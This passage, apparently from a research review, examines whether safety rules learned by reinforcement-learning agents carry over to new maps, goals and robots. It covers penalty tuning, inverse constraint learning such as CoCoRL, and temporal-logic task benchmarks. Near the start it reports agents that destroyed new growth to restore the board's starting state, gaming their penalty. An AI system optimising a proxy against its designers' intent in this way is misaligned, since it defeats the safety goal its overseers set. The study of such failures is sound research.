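On static levels, a moderate penalty made the agents somewhat more cautious, including on the test maps, and modestly lowered their scores. Higher penalties pushed them towards doing nothing. In levels where the only goal was to reach the exit, a penalty of just 0.1 cut the share of successful attempts from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

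A different problem appeared in the levels with random growth, where a cell keeps producing new yellow patterns that a safe agent can ignore. Agents with a penalty of 0.5 destroyed the new growth to return the board to its starting state, and the disturbance to yellow patterns rose from 9% of the maximum to 91%. They had learned to keep the board as it was at the start, which matches "do not disturb things" only where nothing else moves. The penalty encouraged this behaviour, so better transfer would not have helped.

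Crowding is another way to change a layout. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trained three agents among three obstacles, or six in three dimensions, and then added more agents and obstacles without enlarging the map. The paper found that its own method stayed safe as the number of agents grew, using a controller that restricts movement to what the safety constraints allow, while every competing method failed to do so. This again supports enforcing a rule separately, at least for collision rules that engineers can write as equations.

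*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on one set of obstacle layouts and tests them on unseen obstacle positions along the robot's path. It reports how often the robot finishes the task separately from how often it finishes without touching the obstacle, because a policy can transfer its skill to a new layout and still hit obstacles.

### Agents that learn the hazards as they go

An agent that cannot know in advance where the hazards are may still have learned how to locate them safely. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose networks stay fixed after training in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Such an agent uses the record of its earlier attempts at a task, including rewards and costs, to improve its next attempt.

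In their simplest world, the agent moves on a 9-by-9 grid and perceives only its own position. A typical map has 25 obstacles, which the agent can locate only by hitting them, and each hit adds 1 point. The operators limit the expected point total for each attempt separately, unlike the average limit in HazardWorld, so a careful second attempt cannot make up for a first one with too many hits.

Moeini and colleagues' method, SCARED, penalizes only the attempts that go over budget, and keeps raising the penalty while the worst attempt exceeds the budget. They prove that any policy this process settles on earns the most reward possible within the budget, but they do not prove that training will reach such a policy. Only their experiments address unfamiliar maps.

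The experiments separate two kinds of novelty:

- For structurally new tasks, goals and obstacles cluster near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in the test. Moeini and colleagues used this arrangement in the grid and in two simulated robot worlds.
- For new parameter values, the world stays the same and a number changes. Simulated running robots faced target speeds that were missing from training, at multiples between 0.5 and 1 in steps of 0.05.

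The distinction matters because an agent can often handle an in-between speed by blending behaviours it has practised, while a map with its obstacles at the edges requires it to go beyond those behaviours. Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test maps become completely distinct as the clustering gets stronger, but their experiments used moderate clustering, so the two sets of maps overlap. By their formula, a corner cell had about a seventeenth of the centre cell's weight in training and 17 times its weight in the test.

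On the structurally new tasks, SCARED's rewards rose and its costs fell over successive attempts in all three worlds. An alternative that learned by imitating the histories of other safe learners managed this only in the grid, where it used about four times as many steps of experience as SCARED. SCARED also earned more with a larger budget, which suggests it was responding to the rule and not just avoiding risk in general.

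These agents received a cost signal after every hit during the test, whereas agents in HazardWorld's test did not. The result shows that a way of learning about hazards can transfer to a different kind of map, but not that an agent would follow a rule if it received no signal after breaking it.

### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well than skill

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem and would remain even with better training methods. For example, if a drone's destination moves by one metre in open air, its best route turns by a few degrees. If there is a no-fly zone in the way, the same move can make it shorter to pass the zone on the left instead of the right, which changes the whole route. An agent trained on a limited number of destinations will therefore find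 it harder to work out routes to new ones when there is a no-fly zone.

They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the best behaviour to the change in the task that caused it. For a standard class of control problems, they prove that under certain conditions this constant can be arbitrarily larger with a safety requirement than without one. The requirement in the proof is to withstand the worst disturbances, such as gusts of wind, so the theorem does not directly cover prohibitions like "keep off the lava".

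Slutzky and colleagues tested prohibitions by training a network to fly a simulated quadcopter to different places. The network imitated either a teacher that avoided high-risk regions or one that ignored them. It copied both about equally well on the training destinations, but was considerably worse at copying the safe teacher on new ones. These results measure how far the network's actions were from the teacher's, not how often it entered high-risk regions, and it could depart from the safe teacher without entering them.

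In their formulation, the agent already knows which regions are forbidden, as it does in designs like POLCO, which give the policy a map of forbidden cells and leave it to find a safe route to each new goal. With a filter that blocks unsafe movements, the policy has less to do, but the robot can get stuck short of its goal. This happened to some of Kenton and colleagues' agents when a second network could block their moves.

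## Can a rule be inferred from one task and reused on another?

POLCO and its successors depend on someone writing the rule down or programming a penalty for breaking it, but many rules exist only as habits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend helping in the kitchen, who will make toast or wash the dishes without breaking plates, even though nobody told them not to. A household robot would have to learn that rule without anyone writing it down or programming it.

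Inverse constraint learning tries to infer an unstated rule from demonstrations by people or agents that obey it. Developers can then impose the inferred rule on an agent with a different goal. Experiments published between 2021 and 2024 show that this can work. In the clearest successes, though, the developers had given the method a lot of information about which parts of the behaviour served the goal and which served the rule.

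### Why demonstrations of one goal are not enough

Suppose a demonstrator takes 8 steps to fetch a ball when a 4-step route crosses lava. A developer who knows that the ball is the goal, and that shorter routes earn more, can conclude that something on the short route is off limits. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) turns this inference into a training method for simulated robots. A network scores each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). In each round, an agent learns to maximise the known reward while avoiding low-scoring combinations. The method then compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and lowers the scores of actions that only the agent took. It also pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids only what is needed to explain the demonstrations.

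Suppose a demonstrator fetches a ball while avoiding lava, and never enters the far corner of the room, which contains neither. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states a demonstrator never visits into those that are forbidden and those that merely offer little reward. Demonstrations of a single goal may not be enough to tell the two apart. If the method wrongly treats the corner as forbidden, a new agent whose goal is a key in that corner will not fetch it.

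Kim and colleagues explain that a common training technique makes this mistake more likely. Developers often reward an agent for behaving slightly randomly, so during training it occasionally visits every place it can reach. The constraint that best separates this agent from the demonstrator then forbids every place the demonstrator didn't go.

Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several goals. The method trains one agent for each goal, all under the same inferred constraint, and revises the constraint by comparing the agents' combined behaviour with all the demonstrations. If one demonstrator ignored a corridor but another used it, the method still treats the corridor as permitted.

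One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through, at a penalty of 1 per step. There were ten tasks, each with its own demonstrations. A network trained on a single task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls. This is good evidence that training on varied goals produces a more accurate rule, but it doesn't show that the rule holds for a new goal, because all ten tasks were part of the training.

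Kim and colleagues give two theoretical conditions for reusing an inferred rule on new goals. The first allows the rule to be recovered exactly, but it requires as many different optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action (500 for a 10-by-10 grid with five actions), each with a goal it could achieve better by breaking the rule. The second, more realistic condition is that the training goals and new goals are drawn at random from the same source. With enough training goals, agents constrained by the inferred rule will then be almost as safe and successful as the demonstrators, on average across new goals. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many training goals. Agents can still fail on rare goals even if they do well on average, and the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of goals that the source never produces.

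### How CoCoRL infers a rule

The methods above need to know what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. Lindner and colleagues developed a method that doesn't, called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning, or CoCoRL. In their example of drivers at a junction, it doesn't need to know which way each driver wants to go. The method has four steps:

1. The developers choose features, which are measurable quantities that the rule might limit, such as how much of the time a car is speeding.
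2. They average each demonstrator's features over many drives, which turns the demonstrator into a single point.
3. They construct the convex hull of these points, which contains every weighted average of them. With two features, it is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points.
4. They write the edges of the hull as limits and train an agent on the new reward within those limits, using a standard algorithm for constrained problems.

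The hull is safe because the rule limits an average cost, and CoCoRL assumes that this cost is a weighted sum of the features. If two drivers both stay within the limit, a third who copies one of them at random on each drive will also stay within it. So will any other driver with the same average features as the third, even one who takes different routes.

In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulator, the true rule allows a car to speed in at most 20% of steps and to drive too close to another car in at most 20%. Suppose CoCoRL has three demonstrators and must judge two candidate policies for the new goal:

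| | Speeding | Too close | Inside the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 0% | 0% | yes |
| Demonstrator B | 20% | 0% | yes |
| Demonstrator C | 0% | 20% | yes |
| Candidate 1 | 8% | 8% | yes |
| Candidate 2 | 15% | 15% | no |

The hull is a triangle in which the two percentages add up to at most 20. Candidate 1 is inside because it equals 0.2 × A + 0.4 × B + 0.4 × C, and these weights add up to 1. Candidate 2 is outside because it equals 0.75 × B + 0.75 × C, and those weights add up to 1.5.

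Candidate 2 obeys the true rule, since both its percentages are below 20. CoCoRL rejects it because the three demonstrations fit equally well with a stricter rule that caps the total at 20%. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the hull is the largest set of policies that a method can guarantee to be safe. A fourth demonstrator who sped in 20% of steps and drove too close in 20% would turn the triangle into a square that contains candidate 2.

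They also prove that the hull eventually contains the best permitted policy if the demonstrators are optimal or nearly optimal for varied goals and the new goal comes from the same distribution as theirs. The safety guarantee holds even when the demonstrators aren't optimal, as long as every demonstration is safe and the features capture whatever the rule limits. If the rule also protected cyclists but no feature measured the distance to them, the guarantee wouldn't extend to their safety.

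### Why not infer a reward instead?

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues prove two negative results about using it to capture the rule as part of that reward.

Every reward consistent with safe demonstrations may also make unsafe behaviour optimal. Suppose a robot may use each of two corridors for at most half of its trips, so it must split its trips evenly. A reward makes an even split optimal only if it is the same for both corridors. But then using the left corridor every time is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

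Two goals under the same rule may also need different penalties, as the ball and the key did when the agent could cross lava in half of its episodes. This holds even if the developers know both rewards exactly.

Both proofs rely on rules that allow something part of the time rather than ban it outright. Kim and colleagues also point out that the result about shared penalties doesn't apply to their method, which infers one constraint for all goals but adjusts its weight separately for each.

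### CoCoRL on new goals and in new conditions

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 grids, where a rule limited visits to certain cells, and at a simulated road junction. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning and with an idealized imitation method that stores perfect copies of the demonstrators' policies and uses the one that earns the most reward on the new goal.

| Test | CoCoRL | Imitation | Inferred reward |
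|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, familiar goals | safe | same as CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Grid, new goals | safe | same as CoCoRL | unsafe |
| Grid, new dynamics | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Driving, familiar goals | safe | safe, with more reward | often unsafe |
| Driving, left and right turns to straight on | safe | much less reward | more violations than on familiar goals |
| Driving, defensive to aggressive traffic | safe | unsafe | often unsafe |

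Imitation matched CoCoRL on new goals in the grid because the features recorded how often the agent took each action in each cell, so the hull contained only mixtures of what the demonstrators had done. With the kind of reward used there, the best mixture is no better than the best single demonstration. Kim and colleagues criticize CoCoRL for this, arguing that an agent limited to replaying old behaviour can't meaningfully generalize and may do very badly on a new task.

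That criticism applies to the grid but not to the driving test, where the hull used only four features: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. An agent could match the demonstrators on all four while driving straight on, which no demonstrator had done. An agent trained by imitation could only turn left or right.

However, those four features were exactly the ones the true rule limited. The simulator had nine features in total, including one that recorded whether the car had gone straight on. Every demonstrator would have scored 0 on that feature, so a hull built from all nine would have ruled out the new goal. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that using every feature would take more demonstrations, and more diverse ones. The inferred rule transferred to the new goal because the developers had kept the goal out of the features.

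The tests with new dynamics show a more general advantage of CoCoRL. In the grid, each of the agent's moves had a 20% chance of being random during training, but none were random in the test, so copying a demonstrator's moves led to a different number of visits to the restricted cells than in training. CoCoRL preserves the limits on visits instead of the moves, so its agent could choose new moves that stayed within those limits.

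CoCoRL's safety on the road came partly from stopping. When its search found no policy inside the hull, it used a fallback controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards reliably.

The agents with inferred rewards usually avoided crashes (crashing also lowered their reward), but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these interfered with their goal. They broke the rules substantially more often when the penalty was reused with a new goal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the penalty was no longer the right size, which is the same problem as with a fixed penalty for crossing lava.

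### From one robot or task to another

Anwar and colleagues tested whether an inferred rule would transfer to a different robot. They inferred the rule from demonstrations by Ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving away from its starting area. The rule barred Ant from going more than 3 units behind the origin, even though it could walk backwards more easily than forwards. They then applied the inferred rule to an Ant with two disabled legs and to Point, a simpler robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. Part of that circle lies in the forbidden area, so Point would break the rule if it completed the circle.

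Both new robots performed as well as an expert when they used the rule inferred by Anwar and colleagues' method. Two simpler methods produced agents that never broke the rule but earned less reward than an agent that ignored it, even though the test ended an episode at the first violation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the rules these methods inferred were too strict. One of the two, adapted from imitation learning, had matched their method on the original Ant, so neither its performance there nor a count of violations would have shown that it had learned the wrong rule.

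Only the test with Point changed the goal. For that test, the network learned the rule from Ant's position alone, because the two robots' other measurements didn't correspond. This was sensible, but it meant that the network could connect the rule only to location, which was all that the true rule depended on.

Transfer was much weaker in a study where the features left more room for error. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) uses a decision tree to draw boxes around the demonstrators' speeds, accelerations and distances from hazards. Anything outside the boxes counts as a violation. The tree has the advantage that people can read it as a list of conditions. The method was inspired by CoCoRL, but CoCoRL's guarantee doesn't carry over because it applies to a policy's average features, not to individual moments.

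One task, called Goal, was to reach a location while avoiding hazards. In the other, called Push, the robot had to push a box to a location while avoiding the same kind of hazards. These are the results for the simpler of two robots, with cost measured by the true rule:

| Rules learned from | Used on | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Push | Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Push | Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
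| Goal | Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The rules learned from Push were too strict for Goal. They cut the cost by more than four-fifths, but the robot earned hardly any reward. The rules learned from Goal were too lenient for Push and doubled the cost. The true rule was the same in both tasks, so the difference came from what each set of demonstrations included.

Even agents trained with the true rule did badly at Push, and Baert and colleagues note that this limited the quality of the demonstrations. The Push rules may therefore be strict because of poor demonstrations as well as the change of task.

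Rules transferred better between robots doing the same task, though not equally well in both directions. With rules learned from a car-like robot, the simpler robot's reward on Goal was 12.2, close to the 13.9 it earned with its own rules, but its cost rose from 27.9 to 41.0. With rules learned from the simpler robot, the car-like robot's reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9 at about the same cost.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) measured how much of the old goal remains in an inferred rule. Its method infers one reward for everything the demonstrator does, then splits it in two. It attributes as much of that reward as possible to the goal, using features the developers have marked as relevant to the goal, and treats the rest as the rule. In 100 simulated reaching tasks, the resulting rule had almost no correlation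 with the true reward for the goal. The rules from competing methods, including the one by Anwar and colleagues, were highly correlated with it, which shows that goal-rule entanglement was present in those rules before any new agent had trained on them.

The difference affected performance when a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. All the methods learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. With new objects, the success rates of several competing methods fell sharply, while Jang and colleagues' method succeeded in up to 89.1% of attempts. A real robot arm that learned with a bar also carried a T-shaped object. The robot still had to bring an object to a chosen position in every test, so the results support transfer to new objects and positions more than to new kinds of goals.

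### When can demonstrations separate the goal from the rule?

In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study the reverse problem of inferring the goal when the rule is known. Their results help explain why demonstrations alone often can't separate the goal from the rule.

In one example, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first earns 0 and the second earns 2, but a rule limits the second to 75% of choices. The agent also gets a bonus for varying its behaviour. Without the rule, it would choose the second action 88% of the time, so with the rule it stops at exactly 75%. It would also stop at 75% if the second action earned 5 or 50, so demonstrations under the rule can't reveal which reward is correct. The size of the reward can matter when the limit changes. With no limit, an agent that earned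 5 for the second action would choose it more than 99% of the time, rather than 88%.

Their main theorem states when this ambiguity is harmless. They count the inferred rewards as generalizing if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same optimal behaviour in the new conditions. Given an optimal demonstrator and a suitable bonus for varied behaviour, the inferred rewards generalize to every small change in the dynamics and every setting of the limits if and only if each equals the true reward plus a constant. In a world with more than one state, demonstrations from one environment never achieve this if the reward could be any function of state and action.

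The solution is to restrict the possible rewards in advance. Let the columns of a matrix Φ be the patterns of reward that the developers consider possible. Let the columns of another matrix, Ξ, be the safety costs together with the changes in reward that never affect the best behaviour. The demonstrations identify the true reward if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

This means that no combination of the possible rewards, other than zero, can be mistaken for a combination of safety costs and irrelevant changes.

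Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid of 36 cells by inferring the reward under strict safety limits and then removing the limits. They measured the difference between the learned and optimal behaviour without the limits, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the method was given the limits and the fact that the reward was somewhere along the edge of the grid, the difference was about 0.0000001. When it was given the limits but the reward could be in any cell, the difference was 0.02.

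When the inference had the same freedom but no information about the limits, the inferred reward had to account for the rule as well as the goal. This reward kept the difference below 0.01 while the limits were in place, but the difference rose to 0.28 when they were removed. The experiment varied only the limits, so it did not test the theorem's claim about new dynamics.

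## Do agents given formal specifications obey unseen combinations of goal and rule?

An agent that infers a rule from demonstrations can mistake part of the demonstrator's goal for the rule. A formal specification avoids this problem because someone writes both the goal and the rule in a notation with exact meanings. When researchers trained agents on some specifications and tested them on others, the results ranged from almost complete failure to almost perfect obedience. The results depend largely on how much of the specification the agent's policy takes in at once and on whether training treats prohibitions as constraints or as penalties.

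### Goals and rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from simple facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in a blue zone". These three formulas are for a robot that drives among coloured zones:

| Formula | Read aloud | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| F blue | "eventually blue" | Enter a blue zone at some point |
| G ¬yellow | "never yellow" | Stay out of yellow zones throughout |
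| ¬green U blue | "not green until blue" | Enter a blue zone, and stay out of green zones until then |

F blue sets only a goal (reach blue), G ¬yellow sets only a rule (never enter yellow), and ¬green U blue combines a goal with a rule (avoid green until reaching blue). The rule in the combined formula expires once the robot reaches blue. A rule that begins with G never expires, like the rule about lava.

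The symbol ∧ means "and", so F blue ∧ G ¬yellow requires the robot to reach blue and never enter yellow. Replacing F blue with F magenta changes the goal but keeps the rule. In the written formula, the goal and the rule are as separate as the reward and the cost in a constrained Markov decision process.

A longer formula can be broken into steps of the form "reach this, avoid that". One example is ¬(green ∨ yellow) U (magenta ∧ (¬green U blue)), where ∨ means "or". It has two steps:

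1. Reach magenta, avoiding green and yellow.
2. Reach blue, avoiding green.

A program finds these steps by converting the formula into an automaton, a chart of the possible stages of progress, with arrows showing which facts move the agent from one stage to another. Arrows on a path to completion show what to reach, and arrows that lead off every such path show what to avoid.

### What the policy takes in

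LTL2Action, a method from 2021, gives the policy the whole remaining formula. After each move, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to contain only what is left to do. If the formula is ¬green U blue and the robot enters blue, the formula becomes "true" and the task is complete. If the robot enters green first, the formula becomes "false" and the task can no longer be completed. Anywhere else, the formula stays the same. A neural network then converts the formula's structure into numbers for the policy. The policy can therefore choose wrong moves when a new formula has an unfamiliar structure, even if the next step is simple.

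*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead gives the policy a sequence of reach-avoid steps, which helps it plan for later ones. If a robot must visit a blue zone and then a green one, the nearest blue zone may be a poor choice because it is far from any green zone. Looking ahead can also make the robot safer. If it may finish in either green or yellow but must never enter blue, it can pick whichever has the safer route. But DeepLTL trains only on random sequences up to a certain length, so longer ones are unfamiliar to the policy.

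GenZ-LTL, introduced in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), gives the policy only the current step. Where the sensors allow it, the method also merges their readings into two sets, one for what the robot should reach and one for everything it should avoid. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach magenta, avoid yellow" then look alike to the policy. The merged readings serve much the same purpose as POLCO's mask in HazardWorld.

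This should help with unseen formulas because each step of a new formula is familiar, however long the formula is. With four colours, there are 32 possible steps in which the robot must reach one colour and avoid any selection of the other three (4 × 2³). There are 1,024 sequences of two such steps and more than 33 million sequences of five. A policy that takes in whole sequences will meet only a tiny fraction of the long ones in training, whereas a policy that sees one step at a time has just 32 cases to learn. Merging the readings makes those 32 cases look like the same problem.

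GenZ-LTL also handles prohibitions differently from most earlier methods, which reward success and penalize failure and so have the usual weakness of a penalty. It estimates the worst violation ahead from each state and trains the policy to keep it at zero wherever a safe route exists. Guo and colleagues justify this by noting that a robot that enters green before blue can no longer satisfy ¬green U blue. In practice, the training enforces the constraint through a penalty whose weight varies with the state, so it does not guarantee obedience.

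Guo and colleagues tested the two ideas separately, with the forbidden zone between the robot and its target so that the robot could break the rule in every run. A version with the constraint but without merged readings was safer than DeepLTL, and merging the readings improved performance further.

One drawback of GenZ-LTL is that it cannot plan beyond the current step. On four formulas whose sequences of steps DeepLTL had probably seen in training, DeepLTL's successful runs averaged 220 moves and GenZ-LTL's averaged 255. But on four longer formulas, DeepLTL averaged 505 moves and GenZ-LTL averaged 409, so the benefit of looking ahead did not carry over to sequences outside DeepLTL's training.

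### The SpecRLBench comparison

The most direct comparison of these methods is *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark from the research group that developed GenZ-LTL. Its main tests use a grid of letters, a robot among coloured zones and a robot arm that must reach or avoid coloured regions. The letters, zones and regions move to new random positions in every episode. All the methods trained for 15 million steps, and each result averages five random seeds with 100 runs per seed.

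The familiar formulas resemble those used in training. The unseen ones use the same colours or letters in longer and more deeply nested combinations. A run can satisfy the formula, violate it or end without doing either. These are the shares of runs in the zone environment, with familiar formulas first and unseen ones second:

| Method | What it uses | Success | Violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
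| LTL2Action | the whole remaining formula | 58% → 4% | 21% → 40% | 21% → 56% |
| RAD-embeddings | the whole automaton | 92% → 69% | 6% → 15% | 2% → 16% |
| GCRL-LTL | goals chosen by a planning heuristic | 85% → 63% | 9% → 11% | 6% → 26% |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of steps | 84% → 71% | 9% → 13% | 7% → 16% |
| GenZ-LTL | the current step | 98% → 96% | 1% → 1% | 1% → 3% |

GenZ-LTL's results support the argument for handling one step at a time. LTL2Action's results are weaker evidence against using the whole formula, because it often failed even on familiar formulas and its violation rate on unseen ones varied widely between seeds. RAD-embeddings also uses the whole task and did far better. GCRL-LTL breaks the task into separate goals but has no explicit safety constraint, and its success rate fell by 22 points, so breaking up the task is not enough by itself.

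An agent's success rate can fall because it fails to finish the task more often, breaks the rules more often, or both. In the letter grid, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 83% to 70% on unseen formulas, but its violation rate stayed at 3%, so its additional failures were unfinished tasks. With the robot arm, GCRL-LTL's success rate fell from 90% to 82% and its violation rate rose from 10% to 17%, so nearly all its additional failures were broken rules. In the zone environment, LTL2Action failed to finish more often and also broke the rules more often.

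An agent can violate more unseen formulas without becoming less careful, because those formulas can give it more chances to break a rule. In the zone environment, a typical familiar formula has two stretches during which something is forbidden, and a typical unseen one has three. DeepLTL violated 9% of familiar formulas and about 13% of unseen ones, the increase expected if it were equally careful in each stretch (1 − 0.91^1.5). By the same calculation, RAD-embeddings would have gone from 6% to 9%, but it reached 15%. The estimate is rough, since some runs end before the later stretches, but it suggests that DeepLTL's obedience transferred better than its raw violation rates imply.

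### Rules that never expire

Most of the rules in these formulas last only until the next step. SpecRLBench's long-horizon formulas are closer to the main question of whether a rule holds when the goal changes. One tells the robot to keep visiting blue and green indefinitely and never to enter yellow or magenta. Its immediate goal keeps changing, but the rule stays the same. On formulas of this type, the violation rates per run were:

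| Environment | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 56% | 37% | 3% |
| Zones | 46% | 34% | 4% |
| Robot arm | 25% | 6% | 0% |

GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to decide when a situation is too dangerous. Guo and colleagues note that the right threshold, like the right penalty weight, may vary from one formula to another.

Small risks also add up over these long runs. In the zone environment, DeepLTL's violation-free runs completed about 45 rounds of the two colours on average, and GenZ-LTL's about 55. If the risk were the same in every round, violation rates of 34% and 4% would correspond to roughly one violation in 110 rounds for DeepLTL and one in 1,300 for GenZ-LTL. DeepLTL obeyed the rule in the vast majority of rounds, but a robot that completed thousands of rounds would still break it often.

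Guo and colleagues also increased the number of letters the agent had to avoid on its way to a target. Each letter occupies two cells of the grid, so each added letter leaves fewer safe routes. Violations rose substantially for the methods without an explicit constraint. GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate, but its success rate fell too.

The benchmark's unseen formulas contain no new colours or letters, so they test only compositional generalization. More recent methods also challenge the idea that the policy should see as little of the formula as possible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy attend to future subgoals. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy richer information about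 the automaton and reports success on complex formulas where existing methods fail. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the work on unseen formulas to several agents that must coordinate.

### Reusing a skill only when it is safe

Another approach is to check whether a learned skill respects the new rule before using it. Suppose an agent in a grid world based on Minecraft has learned to fetch an axe and to fetch wood. Its new task is to fetch both without touching any wood until it has the axe. Running the two skills in order could break the rule, because the agent's usual path to the axe may cross a cell with wood.

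*LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) stores two conditions with each skill, one that holds while the skill runs and one that holds when it finishes. A skill learned from "fetch the axe without touching wood" carries the condition "no wood yet", so the agent can use it in a new task that also forbids touching wood. It cannot use the ordinary axe skill there, because that skill lacks the condition. If the agent has no suitable skill, it does not start the task.

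After training on 50 tasks, LTL-Transfer completed more than 90% of 100 difficult unseen tasks and all of 300 simpler ones, without breaking any rules. LTL2Action, trained on the same tasks, broke rules about as often as an agent that moved at random. Fifty tasks may be too few for LTL2Action's network to learn what formulas mean from examples, whereas LTL-Transfer checks the conditions by logic. Liu and colleagues also ran 50 new fetching and navigation tasks on a four-legged robot that had learned its skills from 20 training tasks.

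The agent declines to start because it has no skill that it can show to be safe for the task. This resembles avoidance, but the reason is explicit, so its operators can train the missing skill, such as a route to the axe that avoids wood. If the agent failed to move without giving a reason, they would not know what was missing.

### Combining learned tasks

The skills in LTL-Transfer run one after another. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) combines tasks that apply at the same time. In the paper's example, a waste truck collects from homes and businesses and delivers to plants that process rubbish, recycling or hazardous waste. The truck must avoid residential areas when it carries hazardous waste, though at other times it is sent to them.

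For each simple task, the truck learns a set of values that estimate how good each action is for reaching each possible destination. To combine two tasks with "and", the method takes the lower of the two values. A plant that handles both rubbish and recycling has a high value for both tasks, so the lower one is still high. A plant that handles only rubbish has a low value for recycling, so the truck does not choose it. For "or", the method takes the higher value.

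In the earlier version of this technique, "not residential" meant only that the truck could not end its trip in a residential area, so it could still drive through one. Leahy and colleagues define two stronger meanings:

- **Minimum violation:** the truck reaches its destination through as few unwanted regions as possible, and treats them all as equally bad.
- **Prioritized safety:** the truck stays out of the specifically forbidden regions even if this requires a long detour, and then passes through as few other unwanted regions as possible.

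They enforce both with penalties that increase by a large factor, η, at each level of seriousness. Suppose η is 100 and the truck loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step. It then loses 10 points for a step in an unwanted region and 1,000 for a step in a forbidden one. The truck will take a detour of up to about 100 steps to avoid a single step in an unwanted region. The penalties enforce a strict order of priorities as long as η exceeds the length of any route the truck might need. Leahy and colleagues prove that the method works for optimal policies in worlds without randomness, though prioritized safety requires additional assumptions.

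Those assumptions matter when two rules apply at once. Each learned avoidance policy stores only its own best route to a destination. If one policy avoids region C and another avoids region D, their routes may conflict, and the combined agent can move back and forth forever, as in an example from *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*. Developers can instead train a single policy for "neither C nor D", but then they have to anticipate the combination. Minimum violation doesn't have this problem, and its version of "not" needs no separate training when the agent has a fixed list of actions. *Comp-LTL* (2024) uses the same approach to carry out LTL formulas without further training.

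English instructions can also specify the combination. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to translate instructions such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball" into logical expressions, which determined how to combine the agent's learned values. Across 162 tasks, the agent succeeded 92% of the time, as often as one that received the correct expressions. A network that learned all the tasks directly reached about 80%. In another experiment, the agent learned from 81 tasks and did about equally well on the 81 held out, while the direct network did noticeably worse on the held-out ones.

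This is good evidence for compositional generalization, but not that agents obey a rule. The "not" in these instructions specifies which object to pick up and doesn't restrict how the agent gets there. An agent that correctly chooses a red key over a red ball might not avoid balls on the way to the key.

### Who tells the agent what is true?

Nearly all these methods assume that the agent is told which facts hold in each state. SpecRLBench, for example, reports at every step whether the robot is in a blue zone. The agent still has to find its way there using its sensors, but it doesn't have to work out whether it has arrived or broken a rule. GenZ-LTL's merged readings also require sensors that measure each colour separately.

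Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, call this assumption unrealistic and train an agent without it. The agent receives an image of its world and a formula, which might require it to collect an egg and a pickaxe, then reach a door, and never step on lava. It earns 1 point for satisfying the formula and loses 1 if success becomes impossible. These outcomes are indirect evidence of what the words in the formula refer to. If runs keep failing when the agent steps on a certain kind of tile, and lava is the only thing the formula forbids, that tile is probably lava.

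The agent performed almost as well on unseen formulas as one that was told the true facts. But the appearance of the world stayed the same, so the result does not show that the agent would recognize lava that looked different. If it mistook such lava for ordinary floor, it could walk across without registering a violation of the formula.

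## Do language models keep output rules when the request, the combination or the wording changes?

Pannacci and colleagues' agent had to learn from the outcomes of its runs what the words in its formula referred to. Language models usually understand a rule such as "use at most five sentences" before being trained to follow it. This rule limits the form of a text, whatever its subject, and the user's request, such as "summarize this article", is the goal. Short programs can check many output rules, so these rules are easy to test in large numbers.

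Unlike the lava rule, output rules rarely give a model much to gain by breaking them. A model limited to five sentences usually gains little from writing a sixth, and if it writes one anyway, it may have lost count, which is a capability failure. These tests are therefore better at showing whether a skill carries over than whether a model would sacrifice part of its goal to obey.

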